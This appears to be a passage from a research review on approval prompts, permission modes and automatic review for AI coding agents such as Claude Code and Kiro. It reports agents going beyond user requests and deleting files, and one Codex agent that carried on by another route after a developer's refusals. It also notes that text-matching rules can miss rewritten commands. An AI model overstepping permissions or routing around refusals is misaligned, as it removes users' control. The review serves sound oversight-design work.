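If people felt restricted by approval requests, those who could write their own permission rules should avoid requiring them. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) let some participants write their own rules. The 113 participants, none of whom worked in software, supervised an imaginary assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of these went beyond what the user had requested, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass.

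One group approved or refused every action. A second group saw only the actions a model passed on to them, including all seven excessive ones. The third group first wrote four rules, each allowing a type of action, banning it or requiring the assistant to ask.

| | Approve every action | Automatic review | Own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Average number of prompts | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
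| Prompts for excessive actions that people approved | 40% | 46% | 67% |
| Excessive actions blocked | 60% | 54% | 40% |

People in the third group chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, banned the action in 16, and allowed it in 10. Sixteen of the 35 participants chose "ask" every time. The group evidently didn't see being asked as a threat to their freedom. But they hadn't yet experienced the prompts, and they had little freedom to lose, since few of them can have been used to an agent that worked alone.

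The developers who wrote rules had asked to be consulted, but they approved two-thirds of the excessive actions they were asked about. This is partly because anyone who had banned a type of action never saw a prompt for it. But the group also blocked fewer excessive actions overall, so that can't be the whole explanation. Writing the rules may have made people feel that they had already dealt with the risk.

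Habituation doesn't explain the pattern, because the group with the most prompts approved the smallest share of the excessive actions. Eighteen prompts may also be too few to dull anyone's attention, since the testers' refusals had fallen furthest after 50 prompts. Approving an excessive action doesn't prove carelessness either. In the group that decided on everything, 88% let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, a call nobody had requested but many people would welcome.

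The comparison between groups is weakened because Yan first assigned people at random, then recruited more participants for the third group alone, so the groups may differ in other ways. The count of rules doesn't depend on that comparison, but it can't be applied directly to developers, because Yan deliberately excluded them. Still, the 22.4% in the survey by Salerno and colleagues show that some developers also like to be asked.

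### Reports of lost files

In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) collected 290 public reports of agents misusing files, dating from February 2024 to March 2026. "YOLO mode", from "you only live once", is a nickname for bypass mode. They judged that the user's review, or lack of it, had contributed to the misuse in 105 cases. In 80 of these, the user had approved actions automatically. In 31, the prompt had given the user too little information to judge the action. A few cases involved both.

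Zhong and colleagues write that users accept the risk of automatic approval because they would otherwise have to answer hundreds of prompts per session, and they attribute the behaviour to decision fatigue. This explanation is plausible, but the 80 cases establish only that people had automatic approval on and lost files. They don't establish why people had turned it on, since a report about a deleted folder mainly records what the agent did.

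One case does include a reason. A user of the coding tool Cursor disabled its deletion protection because it was blocking the agent from cleaning up duplicate files. The protection stayed off for later tasks, much as refusals on the Dutch donor register outlasted the protests, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project.

Zhong and colleagues also found that an agent's repeated requests to run a command outside its protected environment led users to disable that environment entirely. Reactance could explain this, but so could users wanting their tests to run.

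The reports can't show how risky automatic approval is. It was a factor in 28% of the reported incidents, close to the share of Claude Code sessions that start in bypass mode. But the two figures aren't directly comparable, because the reports cover 13 products and include narrower kinds of automatic approval, and people are more likely to write about spectacular losses. The user was rarely the only cause, since the incidents often involved a model's mistake, a failed technical safeguard or both.

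### Looking for resentment

Developers who feel talked down to tend to say so, as Ronacher did and *Stop asking me* does. If approval prompts commonly provoked reactance, there should be more such complaints when developers explain why they stopped reading prompts or turned them off.

The reasons developers give are mostly time and tiredness. Giri and Raina quote one Kiro user who complained that constant approvals kill "momentum", and another who wrote, "I am really tired of approving every single request." An interviewee told Salerno and colleagues that paying attention to each request "really is exhausting". Another said the agent was supposed to save time, yet "every 10 seconds I have to click something". A third often approved requests without much thought because of a deadline.

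These people are irritated at being interrupted, but none of them expresses a sense of lost freedom in the quotations. None calls the prompts patronising or objects to the vendor's right to impose them.

The strongest complaint about control in the interviews came from a developer who wanted the agent to obey a refusal. While debugging with Codex, the developer turned down several requests, and after a while the agent stopped asking and carried on by another route. "It worked around what I hadn't allowed it to do," the developer said. The agent's behavior threatened the developer's freedom to say no, which the prompts were supposed to protect.

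The wording of the prompts may help explain the lack of resentment. In an example that Zhong and colleagues reproduce, a Codex prompt reads, "Would you like to run the following command?" This gives the user a real choice, unlike the "must" and "should" of reactance experiments. A user might find the question tedious after seeing it many times, but it doesn't imply that the user is incompetent.

Developers may also have felt controlled without this evidence showing it. Amazon chose which complaints to quote, and it was launching a feature that reduces interruptions. The interviews covered how people used agents, what they understood and how they answered requests, and the survey's options came from the interviews. The survey had no option for feeling controlled, apart from an occasional "Other". People may also prefer to call a prompt inefficient because this sounds more professional than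 admitting that it annoyed them. To check, a researcher could collect every public complaint about approval prompts in a given period and count how many describe coercion or condescension, as Lai did with posts about GPT-4o.

### What nobody has measured

On present evidence, reactance explains little, and possibly nothing, about how developers treat approval prompts. Friction best explains why they switch prompts off. Habituation best explains why those who keep them on stop reading them, though Wu and colleagues still leave for future research the hypothesis that closer review declines as requests mount. A smaller group prefers a different arrangement. This ranking rests on timing, the form the opt-outs take and what developers say. It would change quickly if a study found high levels of perceived threat.

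None of these studies asked people whether a prompt threatened their freedom to choose. Yan came closest by collecting ratings of control, effort, understanding and predictability, but people can feel that an agent is out of control, or that its prompts restrict them, without feeling both. None of the studies measured trait reactance or compared neutral wording with controlling wording.

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) reports an experiment that was suitable for studying reactance but did not measure it. Eighty volunteers each used one of four interfaces to approve or refuse 12 actions proposed by an agent. The researchers studied the volunteers' decisions, understanding, speed, workload and confidence. Adding Dillard and Shen's four statements about perceived threat would have taken each volunteer about a minute.

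It would have needed more volunteers, though. With 20 people per interface, a comparison of two interfaces has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.9 standard deviations, but controlling language usually affects anger by only about half that much.

We can't tell from the logs how many developers are defiers either. Suppose that each session belongs to a different person and that only bypass mode counts as unprotected. Since 25% of Claude Code sessions start in bypass mode, the Fréchet bounds imply that at most 25% of users are defiers. The share could be zero as long as no more than 75% of users would have chosen protection for themselves. How many would have done so isn't known, because neither Anthropic nor Amazon has published what new users choose when an agent starts with no setting.

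## How to set an approval default that users keep

A team building a coding agent has to decide which actions need approval, who reviews them, which setting new users start with, how users can leave it and what the prompts say. Friction and habituation seem to explain most of what developers do with approval prompts, so asking less often will probably keep more people on the default than asking more politely. Hardly any experiments have tested these choices with coding agents, so the evidence comes mostly from usage logs, research in other contexts and the changes that Anthropic and Amazon made in 2026.

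### What to ask about

An ask-first default requires approval based on the type of action. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, Claude Code's manual setting requires approval for most actions that edit files, run shell commands or use the network. Running a project's tests and deleting its database are both shell commands, so the user gets much the same prompt for each.

The team could instead ask for approval only when an action is hard to undo, exposes private data or affects other people. This interrupts users less often, makes them less likely to start ignoring the prompts, and brings the default closer to what developers say they want. Microsoft similarly dropped Windows 7 prompts for changes that users made themselves, and found no meaningful difference in malware infections.

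Salerno and colleagues recommend making it clearer whether an action can be undone, and letting users reject a whole approach as well as a single command. The second change might have helped the developer whose agent carried on by another route after several refusals. Repeated approvals are a poor reason to stop asking, because the user may have approved the same command carelessly each time.

Consequential actions can be hard to recognise. A line added to a shell startup file runs the next time the user opens a terminal, even though adding it looks like a harmless text edit. In June 2026, Claude Code began requiring approval before writing files that can run code, even when the user has approved edits in advance (Anthropic, 2026).

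Rules that match the text of a command can also miss other ways of writing it. A developer who wants to approve every upload to a shared repository can write a rule for commands that begin with `git push`. Anthropic warns that this rule misses the same command written as `git -C <dir> push`, so the developer may wrongly believe that the agent can't upload without approval.

Every new exception also adds prompts. On 3 November 2026, Claude Code began prompting users before any web or shell action that would send their email address over the network. Six days later, according to its changelog (Anthropic, 2026), it replaced the prompt with an automatic refusal of one narrow kind of command, so that other commands would no longer be interrupted.

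A prompt delays work the most when nobody is there to answer it. Since September, when Claude Code asks about a dangerous deletion in bypass mode or automatic review, it waits two minutes, then refuses the command and suggests rewriting it. A setting added in November lets users have the program refuse immediately whenever it would otherwise wait for approval. However, someone who returns to an unfinished task may turn off the protection altogether.

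### Who reviews the action

A sandbox limits what a command can reach, so the program can let the command run without asking. Claude Code has an option that does this for shell commands. Kiro's optional local sandbox blocks outgoing network connections unless the user allows them. Sandboxing reduces the number of prompts without relying on anyone's judgement about each command.

The sandbox works less well when a task needs something outside it, because the agent has to ask for an exception. Zhong and colleagues found that repeated such requests led users to disable the protection. A sandbox also doesn't stop the agent from deleting a file inside the project that the user wanted to keep.

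Automatic review tries to make that judgement. Amazon launched its version for Kiro, called "Approve for me", on 10 November 2026. It is off by default. When a user turns it on, Kiro first applies any rules the user has written to allow an action, refuse it or ask about it. If no rule applies, a language model reviews the action. Kiro runs the action if the model judges it safe, blocks it if unsafe, and asks the user if the model can't decide. After three blocked steps in a row, Kiro goes back to asking and gives the reason.

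Anthropic went further by making automatic review the default in Claude Code. It announced the change on 7 August 2026, and the new default took effect on 14 August for new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans. On 25 September it extended the default to interactive sessions that run through other cloud providers or with usage reporting turned off. Anthropic's current *Choose a permission mode* page lists automatic review as the starting setting for all interactive sessions in the terminal and the code editor VS Code in recent versions.

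Claude Code still asks the user about some actions during automatic review:

- actions for which the user has written an "ask" rule
- connected services for which the user's organisation requires approval
- tools that need an answer from the user in order to work
- the first time Claude's file tools read something outside the project's folders
- some deletions that could wipe a critical folder, such as the user's home directory
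- further actions after the reviewing model has blocked three in a row, or 20 in total

Automatic review addresses friction and habituation, but it could itself provoke reactance because it takes away the user's say over individual actions and can refuse something the user wanted. Claude Code lets the user retry a blocked action from a list of recent refusals. Users can also override many blocks by naming the exact action in a message. For example, "clean up the repo" doesn't authorise a force-push, which overwrites a project's shared history, but "force-push this branch" does.

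The reviewing model also follows limits that users set in conversation, such as "don't push". But it rereads the conversation each time instead of storing the limit as a rule, so the limit may be lost if Claude Code shortens a long conversation to save space. Anthropic recommends writing a permanent rule for anything that must never happen. When it launched automatic review, Anthropic also warned that the model may still allow some risky actions, for instance when the user's intentions are ambiguous.

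### How many prompts automatic review removes

Kiro's figures give a rough idea of the reduction. With ordinary approvals, Kiro asked before 15.8 of every 100 actions. Giri and Raina report that when Amazon employees used the new mode for a week, about 30 of every 100 actions went to the reviewing model, which passed about 2% of those to the user:

30 × 0.02 = 0.6 prompts per 100 actions

| Per 1,000 actions | Ordinary approvals | "Approve for me" |
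|---|---|---|
| Prompts to the user | 158 | About 6 |
| Actions a model reviewed | None | About 300 |
| Actions the model blocked | None | Fewer than 3 |

That is about 1/26 as many prompts. If each prompt takes ten seconds, the user spends one minute answering them instead of 26. The median review took less than a second, so 300 reviews might add a few minutes of waiting, but they don't require the user's attention.

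The two samples are not strictly comparable. The 15.8% comes from interactive sessions in Kiro's command-line program, apparently including sessions that started with prompts turned off. The figures for the new mode come from Amazon employees who were trying it out and who may have had different tasks and written more rules than other users.

The figure of 0.6 prompts per 100 actions may also leave out some prompts. Rules handled the other 70 of every 100 actions, and some of those rules may have required Kiro to ask every time. If just 1% of those actions led to a prompt, the total would rise to about 1.3 per 100 actions. For a fair comparison, Amazon would need to randomly assign users to one mode or the other and count every prompt.

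Even a real fall in prompts, followed by a fall in opt-outs, wouldn't prove that users are better protected. A default that silently approved everything would give people little reason to leave it. If everyone's agents attempt equally many harmful actions, and people who opt out have no protection, then:

share of harmful actions stopped = share of users who keep the default × share it stops for them

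If 70% of users keep a default that stops half of harmful actions, it stops 35% of them overall. If 95% keep a quieter default that stops only 30% of harmful actions, it stops 28.5% overall. A company that switched to the quieter default would see opt-outs fall from 30% to 5% while more harm got through.

Anthropic's experiment with paid testers suggests that automatic review can do better on both counts, since it blocked far more of the dangerous commands than the testers did. But a developer who reads every command carefully could lose protection by switching, so the team should count harmful actions among everyone who started with the default, including those who left it.

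### How the setting starts

Preselecting a protective setting reaches people who never open the settings menu, and in most experiments it protected more people than active choice. Active choice is more useful when users want different things or distrust the vendor, because they pick the setting themselves. Lemken argues that defaults can weaken people's control over their decisions and leave some with an unsuitable option, and that active choice reduces both ethical problems.

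Lemken adds that people who have made an active choice tend to justify it to themselves and are less likely to reconsider it. This would help if they chose well. But a newcomer who picks bypass mode during installation, just to get started, may never change the setting.

New users also can't know how often each setting will interrupt them. In September, Anthropic added an estimate of how many of the approval prompts in a user's recent sessions automatic review could have handled. A team could start everyone on a protective default and ask them to choose after a week, when it can show each user a similar estimate from their own sessions.

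The team also has to decide which options to offer. If it offers only ask-first and automatic review, everyone has some protection. If it adds bypass mode, it would learn how many people choose protection for themselves, but some users would give it up. The team could limit that risk by offering bypass mode only to a small random group.

Existing users need different treatment because they may already have chosen a setting. When Anthropic changed the default, people who had set their own starting mode kept it. Claude Code showed them a one-time prompt offering to switch, and their setting stayed the same if they declined. According to Brehm's theory, this should arouse less reactance than overriding their choice.

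On 28 August Anthropic changed the offer to wait until the user had sent or cleared what they were typing, so that pressing Enter to send a message couldn't also answer the question. Someone who accepts a new setting by accident hasn't made an active choice and may be annoyed to discover it later.

Amazon left "Approve for me" off by default, which avoided imposing anything on existing users, but inertia now makes them less likely to turn it on. People who turned off all of Kiro's prompts would gain the most protection from automatic review, but they have to notice the feature and switch it on. Kiro also charges the reviews to users' plans, which gives them another reason to leave it off. Anthropic stopped charging Pro, Max and Team users for reviews when it announced the new default.

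A default far from users' preferences may achieve less than a milder one. In the OECD's offices, a larger cut to the default temperature achieved less than a smaller one. A team that wants approval for every shell command may protect more people by requiring it only for deletions and commands that affect production systems.

### How users can leave

People can leave a default for a single action or for good, and the difference affects how much protection they lose.

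| What the user leaves | Example | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| One action | Kiro's prompt offers "Allow once" | Review of every other action |
| One kind of action | The same prompt offers to create a lasting rule | Review of other kinds of action |
| One session | A developer starts a single Claude Code session in bypass mode | Protection in later sessions |
| Everything | The developer makes bypass mode the starting setting | A few prompts, such as those for critical deletions |

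The narrowest opt-outs should be the easiest to find. If the only way to stop one kind of approval prompt is to turn off all of them, a user who objects to that kind will lose all the protection. Narrow opt-outs address both friction and a poor fit with the user's preferences. They should also reduce reactance, because users regain some freedom without having to search through the settings.

In August Anthropic added an option labelled "Yes, and switch to auto mode" to Claude Code's prompts for shell commands. It appears when a frustrated developer might otherwise look up how to enter bypass mode. But a careful developer could also choose it without thinking and stop reviewing commands personally. Claude Code leaves the option out when one of the user's own rules caused the prompt, because auto mode would still prompt for that action.

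How long an exit lasts matters too. In VS Code, Claude Code remembers a user's choice of manual approval or automatic review for later conversations, but a switch to bypass mode applies only to the current one. This keeps a decision made for one urgent job from lasting for months, as it did for the Cursor user who later lost most of a project. Someone who wants bypass mode all the time may come to resent choosing it for each conversation, but they can make it permanent in their personal settings.

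An opt-out should also apply only to the person who made it. Since September, Claude Code has ignored bypass mode when a project's files request it, so one developer can't turn off protection for everyone who opens it. Automatic review also blocks the agent from starting another agent without approvals.

Permissions that users granted earlier can weaken a new default. When a user switches to automatic review, Claude Code suspends broad permissions, such as one that allows every shell command, and restores them when the user switches back. Narrow permissions stay in force. Without the suspension, many of the users who had pre-approved nearly everything would get little from the review.

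Anthropic put a warning in the name of the option that starts bypass mode, `--dangerously-skip-permissions`. The name might stop someone who hadn't realised the risk, and colleagues may notice it in a shared script. But an experienced developer could find the name condescending, or even take it as a dare. No published experiment seems to have compared such names.

A larger share of sessions starts with approval prompts off in Claude Code than in Kiro, where the option has the milder name `trust-all-tools`. The products and their users differ too much for this to show that Claude Code's alarming name attracts people, but the name clearly doesn't deter everyone. Developers can also save the command under a shorter name and never see the warning again.

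Anthropic could test the name fairly easily, because `--permission-mode bypassPermissions` does the same thing. In the program's instructions, it could show one name to half of new users and the other name to the rest, then compare how many in each group enter bypass mode and how threatened they feel.

### What the prompt says

Wording mainly treats reactance and suspicion. It does little about friction, and can add to it if the courteous version takes longer to read.

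Explaining a default seems safe. In the disclosure experiments, telling people about a default usually didn't weaken it, and explanations that seemed voluntary sometimes strengthened it. The program could show a short reason for the default and directions for changing it once, when the user first starts it. Claude Code does part of this by showing a notice with a link the first time it starts someone in automatic review.

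Another approach is to remind people that they can refuse. In the "but you are free" technique, the person making a request adds words such as "but you are free to accept or refuse". According to *The One (Really Easy) Persuasion Technique Everyone Should Know*, a 2013 review by Carpenter of 42 studies with more than 22,000 people found that the technique doubled the chances of agreement. The exact words mattered little, but the effect was weaker when the request wasn't made face to face.

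A newer meta-analysis, *The effectiveness of the “But-you-are-free” technique*, pooled 52 experiments with 19,528 people and found an average effect of 0.44 standard deviations. For a yes-or-no request, that roughly doubles the odds of agreement, so if 30% of people would agree to a plain request, about 49% would agree to one with the extra words. The effect was again stronger face to face, and only seven studies had a low risk of bias, so a line of text in a terminal will probably have a smaller effect.

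Where the phrase appears matters more than these averages suggest, because the technique makes people more likely to comply with a request. In an approval prompt, the agent is asking to run a command, so adding "you are free to refuse" might make users more likely to approve it, even if it is dangerous. The phrase fits better where the program recommends the protective setting, as in "We suggest leaving review on, but you are free to turn it off."

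The chatbot experiment by Cox and colleagues offers some support for gentler wording in general. The polite chatbot made people feel less threatened and less angry than the direct one did, and they rated its messages more persuasive (3.44 out of 7, compared with 2.62). These ratings, too, come from imagined situations.

Cox and colleagues also tried a chatbot that hesitated and let its disapproval slip out before correcting itself. One reply began, "Oh, you're going for something that might not... uh, support a balanced lifestyle." People found this chatbot more surprising than the polite one, but rated it about as threatening to their freedom as the direct one (2.83 and 2.75 out of 7). Making a prompt sound more human therefore doesn't necessarily make it feel less controlling.

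Some participants found the polite messages boring. This may not matter for an approval prompt, because it doesn't need to be entertaining and participants reported paying about equal attention to all three styles. But each participant had only two conversations, so the experiment can't show whether people would still read a polite message after seeing it many times.

Describing the consequences in an approval prompt probably helps more than adding polite phrases. A prompt could read, "This deletes 40 files that you can't restore. Run it?" This gives the user a reason to stop without implying that they are careless, and it follows Salerno and colleagues' advice to make reversibility clear. It also addresses rational neglect, because the user can see what they would lose by making a mistake.

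The description has to be accurate, though, and users need to see the command itself. In October, Anthropic stopped letting users approve a blocked action from the list of recent refusals if they couldn't read the whole action, even if the terminal window was just too short to show it. This slightly inconveniences only people who were about to approve something they hadn't fully seen.
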